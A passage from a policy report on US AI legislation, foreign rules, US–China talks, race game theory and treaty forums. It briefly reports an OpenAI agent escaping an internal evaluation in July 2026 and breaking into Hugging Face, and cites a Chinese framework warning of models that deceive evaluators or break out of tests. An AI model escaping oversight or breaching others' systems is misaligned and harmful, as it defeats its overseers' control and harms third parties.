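| Who tests models | Licensed private organisations | Independent private organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Power to block | Temporary emergency orders | No release without approval | Commerce Secretary can block release, and the regulator can limit how fast abilities or inputs grow |
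| Start | Main rules due within 180 days | Not reported | Emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |
| State law | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive |

The bottom row shows a recent change. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would have given the federal government power over models but also overridden the states' AI laws.

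The FRONTIER Act would do the least for a treaty. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the July version covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk (at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident). A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the Secretary would need a new finding to renew it. An order might stop one dangerous model, but a treaty would require a standing limit on future models, and the Secretary could hardly make findings about models that nobody has built yet.

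The bill would let the regulator raise the 10²⁶ threshold, but the summary mentions no power to lower it. A regulator enforcing a treaty would have to lower the threshold as algorithms improved.

The MONITOR Act is tougher because it would create a full licensing system. But a company would need approval only to release a model, and by then it would have finished training the model and might already be using it for its own research. Only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with development. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, enforce limits on how fast companies' models gain abilities or on the "inputs" to development, which would presumably include compute. Hashim and his co-authors think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Their main complaint is the 18-month wait before most of the bill takes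 effect. If the president signed it in mid-2027, the wait would end around the end of 2028.

The Sanders and Casar bill goes further and would permanently ban superintelligence. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), its definition includes systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". That wording would cause trouble, because a company could argue in court for years about which humans and which tasks to use for the comparison.

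### The states and the White House

So far, US states have done most of the legislating. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has a similar law. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces state legislators' shift from liability toward transparency to the fight over California's vetoed 2024 bill. None of these laws lets a state cap training, and the US Constitution forbids states from making treaties.

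States have also retreated. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its AI law with a milder one based on giving people notice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In Utah, a Republican's safety bill passed a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House had told the Senate's leader the bill was unfixable.

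President Trump has consistently opposed state AI laws, and in December 2025 he ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them. His record on federal control is less clear. Officials grew alarmed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model called Mythos with unprecedented hacking abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) describes a remarkable shift in their views afterwards. In June, Trump issued an order asking developers to submit models for voluntary review up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

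Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from public use. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that members of both parties demanded to know the legal basis, a legal technology company sued, and the department lifted the controls at the end of the month. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the administration's measures a de facto licensing regime.

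That month is evidence that a president who wanted a treaty could start restricting companies without waiting for Congress, but also that the restrictions might not last. A Chinese negotiator would have little reason to trade a lasting commitment for an American order that the Commerce Department can withdraw within weeks.

In September Trump called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". The same month he signed an accord on AI regulation with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and focused on measures such as internal and external safety audits, though the accord leaves room for regulation later. The White House has since told frontier developers to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The accord may help create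 a profession of AI auditors, which two of the three bills would need, but it gives the government no new power over a company that ignores it.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when rules end up serving the companies they are meant to restrain. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The suspicion is reasonable, since established companies in many industries have welcomed rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

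This version of the charge doesn't fit the FRONTIER Act well. The Act's heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI over three years, so they wouldn't apply to a start-up.

The charge is stronger when a company asks for a weak federal law in place of tougher rules. Anthropic circulated a draft bill in 2026. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge, and no other federal agency could suspend one. The draft would also override some state laws. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill might make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is today. A president trying to carry out a treaty would be worse off with that bill than with no bill.

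### What Europe and China require

The European Union already has binding rules for frontier models. Since August 2025 its AI Act has put extra duties on companies that offer the most capable models in the EU. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Companies must test these models, reduce any large-scale risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, and it can require them to withdraw a model from the European market.

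These powers apply to models that companies offer in Europe, and hardly anyone trains frontier models there. An American company could avoid them by training a system of any size at home and not offering it in Europe. In November 2025, the Commission proposed softening another part of the law by postponing the rules on high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus among American states and foreign governments that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. That would give treaty negotiators a common starting point, though a published framework constrains developers much less than a limit would.

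China's rules give the state more control over releases. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register if their services could influence public opinion. The assessment mostly tests what a model will say. A 2024 technical standard, for instance, requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it shouldn't answer. The rules exempt systems that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public. Chinese lawmakers had a general AI law on their agenda in 2023 and 2024 but left it off the 2025 plan.

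China's government probably needs a new statute less than America's does, because it can give its companies orders directly. But outsiders can't easily see whether it has given those orders, which is a problem for a treaty.

### How quickly legislatures act

Congress has left popular measures on marijuana, asbestos and the Cuba embargo undone for years, and its handling of AI has looked similar. Lawmakers split the House AI package into 11 bills because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that several of the bills cleared the science committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, some incoming committee leaders are now lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdiction.

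A shock can speed up legislation. In autumn 1937 a Tennessee company sold a liquid antibiotic that it had dissolved in a poison, and more than 100 Americans died. No law had required the company to test the drug. A bill to strengthen drug regulation, stuck in Congress since 1933, became law in June 1938. It required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug and allowed the government to refuse permission. Congress passed the Patriot Act even faster, within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

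Shocks often fail to produce laws, however. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at a school in Newtown, Connecticut. About 90% of Americans favoured background checks for more gun sales. The following April a bill to require them got 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. The opponents were a minority, but they cared more about the issue.

AI looks more like drugs in 1937, because the drafts exist and few ordinary voters will turn against a politician for regulating OpenAI. But the first real test produced no law. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from an internal evaluation and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems. More than four months later, the bill was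 still in committee.

The bill might not even have covered the breach. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it applies to systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, whereas the breach began in a test with an unreleased model. A bigger shock might well produce a law, but lawmakers would probably write it to address that particular accident. People who fear superintelligence have another reason not to rely on shocks, because they think the first serious one could kill everyone.

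The new Congress will be friendlier to regulation, but the president can veto what it passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, and Lau and colleagues calculate that Democrats would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. That much Republican support is conceivable, given that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year freeze on state AI laws (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). But senators who voted to let states regulate the industry may not support federal limits. Before 2029, a weaker law that Trump would sign seems more likely than a strong one passed over his veto.

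### A statute that could carry a treaty

The law would need to give officials power over training, through licences or a cap, as well as power to block releases, because a treaty on development has to work before a model exists. It would also have to cover the government's own projects. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, and no rival power would accept a limit on companies that left the Pentagon free to build the same system.

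Inspectors need a legal right to enter AI companies. The SAFE AI Act is a good start because it would put American officials inside them, but a treaty would probably bring in foreign inspectors as well. Congress has allowed this before, in a 1998 chemical weapons law that lets international inspectors into private plants, with a warrant if the owner objects. That law also lets the president refuse any inspection on national security grounds. If Congress copied that clause into an AI law, China would surely want the same power.

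Companies would also have to report large training runs and the data centres capable of them. President Biden imposed such a duty by executive order in October 2023, requiring developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, but a statute would have been much harder to undo.

A testing law also needs funding for staff. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a testing requirement binds only to the extent that CAISI has the people and tools to keep up with every frontier release. Private auditors can't make up for a shortage at first, because there is no independent market for such checks yet, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* points out. The House draft of June 2026 would authorise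 $100 million a year for CAISI for three years. By comparison, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission spends close to $1 billion a year and recovers most of it from the companies it regulates. Charging AI developers similar fees would also give an AI regulator some protection if a later Congress kept the law but cut the budget.

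## Finding terms the United States and China would both accept

American limits on AI would be easier to pass and keep in place if China accepted the same ones. But neither government will accept limits unless it prefers a deal to an open race. A simple game shows what that preference depends on.

### The race as a game

Two rival states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. The result depends on five quantities:

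- W is what a state gains if it races alone and avoids a catastrophe.
- L is what the other state loses by being left behind.
- D is what each state loses in a catastrophe, such as losing control of the AI.
- p is the chance of a catastrophe if one state races.
- q is the chance if both race. It is higher than p, since rivals in a close race take more risks.

If both states hold back, each gets 0. Each also gets 0 if both race without a catastrophe, because neither gets ahead.

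Take a state whose rival is holding back. It gets 0 by holding back too. If it races, it gains W with probability 1 − p and loses D with probability p. Holding back is therefore at least as good when

pD ≥ (1 − p)W

If its rival is racing, a state that holds back suffers either the catastrophe or the loss L from being left behind, so its expected harm is pD + (1 − p)L. If it also races, it avoids that loss but makes a catastrophe more likely, and its expected harm is qD.

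The table shows what a state can expect under invented numbers, with W and L both 10 and D 90.

| Risk and choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| p = 5%, q = 10%: hold back | 0 | −14 |
| p = 5%, q = 10%: race | +5 | −9 |
| p = 15%, q = 20%: hold back | 0 | −22 |
| p = 15%, q = 20%: race | −5 | −18 |

When p is 5%, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. So both race and get −9, though each would have got 0 if both had held back. Promises don't solve this prisoner's dilemma, because each state gains by breaking its promise if the other keeps its own.

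When p is 15%, it is no longer worth the risk for a state to race while its rival holds back. Each state does best by doing what it expects its rival to do, whether that is racing or holding back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare. Restraint could last without punishment as long as each side believed the other was holding back.

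That belief doesn't have to be very firm. With p at 15%, holding back is the better bet if a state thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to do the same. With p at 12% and q at 17%, that threshold rises to 68%. Leaders who see more danger therefore need less trust, but they would still need some unless the danger were very high. If q stays five percentage points above p, holding back against a rival that races is better than racing only once p reaches 55%.

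The decision to race also depends heavily on how leaders weigh catastrophe against victory. With the numbers above, racing alone stops being worthwhile when p reaches 10%. A leader who thought a catastrophe was 99 times as bad as victory was good would stop at 1%, and one who thought it was only as bad as victory was good would keep racing up to 50%.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his co-author on a book about superintelligence, believe the real odds are far worse than any of these. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the book's website, If Anyone Builds It, concedes that some state might race if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. But it argues that no government that understood the danger would race, and that a coalition of frightened powers could deter one that disagreed. The two-state game leaves out that possibility.

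The obvious objection is that leaders believe in W far more than in p. In September 2026 President Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). A military or economic advantage is also easier to picture than a catastrophe that nobody has seen. Still, Trump has begun to voice both beliefs. At a press conference on 20 November he said "Whoever wins SI wins", using his own abbreviation for AI (Global Times, 2026, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*). He also worried there that the technology "may be too super" (KJZZ, 2026, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*). The objection describes leaders in 2026 fairly well, but it may not hold after a serious accident.

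The game also treats the rivals as equals, which they aren't. Suppose both governments think the United States would win an open race 70% of the time. If the race caused no catastrophe, the United States could expect to gain 4 (70% of 10, minus 30% of 10), and China to lose 4. American leaders would prefer mutual restraint to an open race only if they put q above about 4%, while Chinese leaders would prefer it at any level of risk. On this reasoning, China should want a deal more than the United States does, though it might not if the deal made its inferior position permanent.

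In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model such a race in more detail, letting any number of teams choose how much safety to give up for speed. In their model, disaster becomes more likely when there are more teams, when the teams are more hostile to one another, and when they know more about one another's abilities. The last result matters for diplomats because exchanging information about progress, without any limits, could make a race worse. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the race to superintelligence is already a stag hunt. In their view, a state that believes superintelligence would bring military dominance must also expect its rivals to consider war to prevent it.

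### Each government also has to win at home

Robert Putnam's article *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game, in which governments bargain with each other while each also bargains with the people at home who can block a deal, such as legislators, generals and large companies. Putnam calls the set of deals these people would accept a government's win-set. Two governments can reach a lasting deal only if their win-sets overlap.

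Foreign pressure can widen a win-set. At the 1978 Bonn economic summit, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let its oil prices rise to the world level. Putnam found that some officials in each country already wanted the policy foreigners were demanding, and they used the summit to beat their opponents at home. An AI treaty might work the same way if each government contained people who wanted limits for their own reasons.

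A narrow win-set can help a negotiator, who can truthfully say that the Senate would reject anything more. But if both win-sets are narrow, they may not overlap. Before the 1963 test ban, for example, the Soviet Union offered up to three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, so the treaty left out underground tests.

Elections can widen the range of terms the United States would accept, because politicians who refuse limits on AI can lose votes. Elections can also make Chinese leaders more cautious, because the next president may abandon a promise made by the current one. But no election puts pressure on Chinese leaders, so supporters of a treaty need to know what would push them to accept limits.

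The Communist Party's hold on power matters most. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, has warned that misuse of AI could threaten political security, ideological stability and critical infrastructure, according to the Bulgarian report *Китай отговори* from Vesti.bg. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told a meeting of the Politburo, the Party's two dozen or so most senior officials, that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. Leaders this worried about what a chatbot might tell people may be quick to fear AI that nobody can control. But they could also decide that the Party's survival depends on having the most powerful AI.

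Public anger can also move China's leaders, at least when it doesn't challenge the Party's rule. Thick smog covered Beijing in January 2013, complaints spread across the Chinese internet, and in March 2014 the premier declared war on pollution. That November, Xi and President Obama announced a climate deal in which China said its carbon emissions would peak around 2030. Burning less coal would reduce both smog and carbon emissions, which made the promise to Obama politically easier for Xi at home. AI has produced no comparable anger in China, where most people polled say they like it.

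Chinese leaders also seem to care about their country's reputation. In 1996 China signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests, although it had carried out only 45 and the United States more than 1,000. In *Social States* (2008), Alastair Iain Johnston argues that rewards and threats can't explain the decision, and that Chinese leaders didn't want to be seen blocking a treaty that most of the world supported. But China had finished its own series of tests less than two months before signing.

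In 2026 the most visible pressure came from American export controls on AI chips. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that Beijing aims to stop a "spiral of additional export controls". The United States could therefore offer concessions on export controls in a deal, although its officials disagree about whether it should.

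### The Baruch Plan of 1946

The first attempt to put a dangerous new technology under international control failed partly over the order of the steps. In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, about nine of them, and the Soviet Union was working urgently to build its own.

That March a committee led by Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, and a group of advisers under David Lilienthal published a plan. They thought inspectors could never reliably police nuclear plants run by rival governments, so they proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant itself. If a government was caught running one, other states would know at once that it was breaking the rules.

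President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the offer. On 14 June Baruch presented a tougher version to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission. He added punishment for violators and insisted that no state could use its Security Council veto to escape it. Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones, but only after the control system was working.

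Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first sign a convention that banned making or using atomic weapons, then destroy all existing ones within three months of its entry into force. Separate committees would discuss how to check compliance, and the veto would stay.

Each side proposed an order of steps that left the other exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its bomb project while the Americans still had their bombs. If the Americans had then stopped halfway, they would have kept their monopoly. The Soviet Union would also have lost its veto in a United Nations where the United States could usually count on a majority. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs without being able to check whether Soviet engineers were building some. The negotiators couldn't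 find a midpoint between the two offers because the dispute was about who would go first.

The commission approved the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved nothing because the plan couldn't work without the Soviet Union. In June 1947 Soviet diplomats went further and offered periodic inspections of declared plants, but the Americans thought this far too weak. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

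Each side might have risked less at any one time if the Americans had handed over a bomb or two for each group of mines that the Soviet Union opened. But better drafting might not have saved the plan. Barton Bernstein, in *The Quest for Security* (1974), concludes that neither government was ready to take the risks that the other required. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) shows that Stalin had made the bomb an urgent priority in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. If Stalin wanted a bomb whatever the terms, no agreement would have been acceptable to both governments.

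AI raises a similar problem of who makes the first concession, although the American lead is much smaller than it was in 1946. The United States wants to keep its chip controls while it talks, and China wants them lifted. If China accepted a freeze first, it would lock in the American lead. If the United States lifted the controls first, it would give up part of that lead in return for a promise from China.

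### What Beijing says about slowing down

In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown in AI development and said it would require cooperation with China. He also called for continued limits on sales of advanced chips to China and warned that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. Two days later the Chinese Foreign Ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, as Castillo and Chan report. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, asked all parties to promote open and inclusive development, according to Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*.

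China rejected terms that would have slowed both countries, but China more than the United States. This is weak evidence of how it would respond to equal terms, which the United States hasn't publicly offered.

Other evidence gives more reason to doubt that China would accept a treaty. According to Vesti.bg, Chinese leaders treat domestic regulation and the international AI race as separate matters, and are not yet willing to accept outside limits on development. They continue to support faster AI development to raise industrial productivity. Xi also presents China as a pioneer of open-source AI, which would be hard to reconcile with a treaty restricting who could have the most powerful models.

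Chinese experts take the technical dangers seriously. A national standards committee's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* warns about models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, and it asks developers to check safety during training. In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the technology analyst Poe Zhao points out that the framework is only guidance. It gives no independent evaluator a legal right to watch a model in training.

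Xi speaks of keeping AI under human control. According to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), he urged AI safeguards on Trump at the White House in September, while Trump resisted curbs. The phrase "under human control" commits China to very little, since a government can develop AI as fast as it likes and still claim that humans are in control. But American negotiators could use it to ask what China would do if a developer could not show that its next model was controllable.

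### The talks so far

The two governments have discussed AI on and off since November 2023, when Xi and President Biden agreed to set up formal talks. Carnegie Endowment (2023) called this agreement modest and noted that China's statement about it was vaguer than the American one. When officials met in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese about American restrictions. No second round followed. In November 2024 Biden and Xi did agree that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

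Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. After their May summit in Beijing, Trump said they had discussed possibly working together on guardrails. Asked which ones, he said "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026). The Chinese Foreign Ministry then confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to start a dialogue between their governments, as The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing* reports. American media had reported three topics for the summit, none of them a limit on development. The Wire China lists them as unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and misuse of open-source tools by groups outside government.

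Xi's state visit to Washington in September produced the firmest results, since both governments put the same two points in writing. They would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. According to the American fact sheet, the two sides also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China's list of outcomes still calls it artificial intelligence (Xinhua, 2026, *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit*).

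Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's written account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), presents human control of AI as something Xi said, not something the two presidents agreed on. Trump said the next day that they were "going to do some joint guardrails", but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both presidents thought AI should not carry out major military actions on its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

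| Point | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on AI | In writing, September | In writing, September |
| Channel for AI incidents | In writing, September | In writing, September |
| Human control of AI | Bessent, in an interview, about military decisions | In writing, November, as Xi's view |
| Joint guardrails | Trump, at a press conference | Absent from the account of the Shenzhen meeting |
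| Limits on developing frontier AI | Nothing | Nothing |

No written statement after the talks mentioned the military understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). If the understanding covers all major operations, it is broader than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, but either government could deny it more easily.

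The November round of the dialogue seems to have produced no public result. Bessent had said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. By early December, neither government appeared to have published an account of such an exchange or a date on which officials had met for it.

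The incident channel could lay some of the groundwork for a treaty. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its large AI companies report serious incidents at home. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. A treaty would also need domestic reporting and an agreed threshold. As of late September, however, it wasn't clear which incidents would count, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The channel would also help only if both governments answered it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

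In May, the American and Chinese governments both praised a relationship of "strategic stability". *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares their accounts and shows that they meant different things by the term. Shared definitions of AI risks would therefore be a sensible early goal. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, a Chinese think tank, has worked with the Brookings Institution in Washington on a common glossary of AI terms. Definitions don't restrict AI by themselves, but negotiators can't ban "self-improvement" or "loss of control" until they agree on what those terms cover.

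Some observers doubt that the talks will go much further. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September results might be close to the most the relationship could bear. He pointed out that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wants to keep the talks narrow, and wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar, thinks delay suits Beijing. In *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), he says Xi's goal was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking".

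McGuire's judgement fits what the governments have signed. But Trump called fears about AI a hoax in September and by late November was promising joint guardrails with Xi. Because his view changed so quickly and could change back just as quickly, nobody can be sure how far the two governments would cooperate.

### What each side could offer

Two sides can agree to unequal limits. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States could each have. American codebreakers had read Tokyo's cabled instructions to its delegates, so the American negotiators knew the lowest ratio Japan would accept and held out for it. In return, Britain and the United States promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. Many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio from the start, and in 1934 Japan gave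 notice that it would leave the treaty.

A similar AI treaty might allow American companies more computing power for frontier training than Chinese ones, while giving China more advanced chips for permitted uses, such as running finished models in hospitals and factories. To avoid the kind of resentment Japan felt, the ratio would probably have to change over time. Inspectors would have to know where the chips went, and a government that fears espionage will not like letting them in. For now, Washington seems to want a more limited trade. Cui Fan, a professor of trade in Beijing, told Global Times that the Americans appear to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping their technological advantage.

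American policy is also moving away from such a trade. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the controls again, including on data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power. A rule further restricting China's access to advanced chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The next day Trump said that he wanted to sell China only "older chips", and that he could accept selling none. A serious argument for his position is that China would keep any chips it bought under a treaty even if it later broke the treaty.

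The offer may also lose value over time. According to Bessent's account in The Straits Times, China has placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip it can buy under licence, because it is trying to build its own. He thinks China is probably many years behind. If he is right, the United States could offer chips in exchange for a concession for some years, but China will need them less as its own factories improve.

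China has its own leverage through the minerals that chipmakers need. It had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and the suspension was due to expire in late November. A promise of steady supplies might help balance a deal, but American leaders would probably want verifiable restraint from China much more than they want minerals.

The two governments could divide the bargain into small, matching steps to avoid the deadlock of 1946. Each might begin by declaring its largest data centres. After both had let inspectors count the chips in a few of them, the United States could release a batch of chips and both could accept a temporary cap on the largest training runs. Either side could withdraw, but it would gain little from any single step. Trump's stated plan to stop American companies from building data centres abroad would make this simpler,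 because fewer sites would be in other countries.

The two countries might also start with a narrower ban, on AI that improves itself without human direction. China's safety framework already lists that danger, and the draft SAFE AI Act would let an American regulator restrict it. Fewer people in either country would have reason to object to this ban than to a limit on all frontier training. But automated AI research is also how a government that believes in W expects to gain its lead.

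## Choosing the forum and the number of states

If the United States and China wanted a deal on AI, they would still have to decide where to negotiate it and which other states to invite. That choice determines who can block the text and whom it will bind. Governments could use a forum that is open to all states and works by consensus, so a decision passes only if nobody objects. A group of willing states could write a treaty without the great powers and hope those powers join later. Or the leading powers could make a small agreement among themselves and then open it to everyone else.

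### Why voluntary agreements tend to stay small

No world government can force a state to stay in a treaty. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett therefore analyzed self-enforcing agreements, which no party gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

In the simplest version of Barrett's model, all states are alike. Restraint costs a state c and gives every state, itself included, a benefit of b. Because c is larger than b, no state gains by restraining itself alone. If k states sign an agreement and keep it, each of them gets kb − c, while each outsider gets kb for nothing. The signatories decide together whether to hold back, and they do so only if it leaves them no worse off than if nobody did:

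kb ≥ c

The stable group is the smallest k that meets this condition.

Suppose there are ten states. Each state that holds back gives every state, including itself, a benefit b of 1, but loses c, which is 3.5. Three signatories would each get 3 − 3.5, a loss, so they wouldn't hold back. Four would each gain 0.5. If one of the four left, the other three would stop holding back and the state that left would get nothing, so it stays. The six outsiders each gain 4. An outsider that joined would get only 5 − 3.5, or 1.5, so it stays out. If all ten held back, each would gain 6.5, but that agreement wouldn't last, because a state that left would get 9 while the other nine held back.

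Barrett's gloomiest result appears when the cost changes.

| Cost of restraint (c) | States in the stable group | Gain per member | Gain per outsider | Gain per state if all ten joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 8.5 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 0.5 | No outsiders | 0.5 |

Everybody joins only when cooperation is hardly worth having. Where it would achieve most, nearly everybody leaves it to somebody else.

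Several of the model's assumptions fit AI badly. States differ greatly, since American and Chinese developers do almost all frontier training. Kenya would give up almost nothing by signing a limit on such training, so c is close to zero for Kenya and for most other countries.

The model also assumes that each state's restraint helps by the same amount, as it roughly does with carbon emissions. If a single uncontrollable superintelligence could kill everyone, restraint by every capable state but one might only buy time. A state that stayed out and raced would then endanger itself, so it could not free-ride on the others' restraint. Barrett found something similar in *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes* (2013). If states know exactly where a catastrophe begins, and the burden of avoiding it is small enough, a treaty only has to coordinate them. But each state is tempted to do a little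 less than its share when the threshold is uncertain.

In *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this with groups of ten people who could pay into a common pot to avoid a large loss. Groups mostly avoided the loss when they knew how much the pot needed, but almost always failed when they knew only a range. This is a bad sign for AI treaties, because nobody knows how capable a system has to be before its makers lose control of it.

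In Barrett's model, a state outside the treaty only benefits from the members' efforts, but in an AI race it might overtake the members and threaten them. The model therefore probably understates the temptation to leave for the few states able to race. It also leaves out penalties such as trade restrictions, which can make staying out expensive.

For AI, which states join matters much more than how many. The United States and China matter most, followed by the states that make chips or chipmaking machines and those that could host a very large data centre.

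### Thirteen years on autonomous weapons

The talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control, are the longest test of a consensus forum on an AI issue. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation told Goldberg in an interview that an investigator for the UN Human Rights Council raised the subject in 2013. The next year, she said, states began discussing it under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as incendiaries. That convention has 128 parties, and any one can block a decision, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*.

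Consensus can sometimes produce a ban. In 1995 the same convention's members agreed to prohibit blinding lasers before any army had made them a standard weapon, although no great power strongly wanted to keep them.

By autumn 2026 a treaty on autonomous weapons had broad support. More than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate one, and states had already agreed on a draft text by consensus, according to *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the treaty. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a resolution on the subject in a UN General Assembly committee. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes two timetables proposed before the November review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Seven countries wanted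 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol in 2027. Peru's ambassador proposed 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028.

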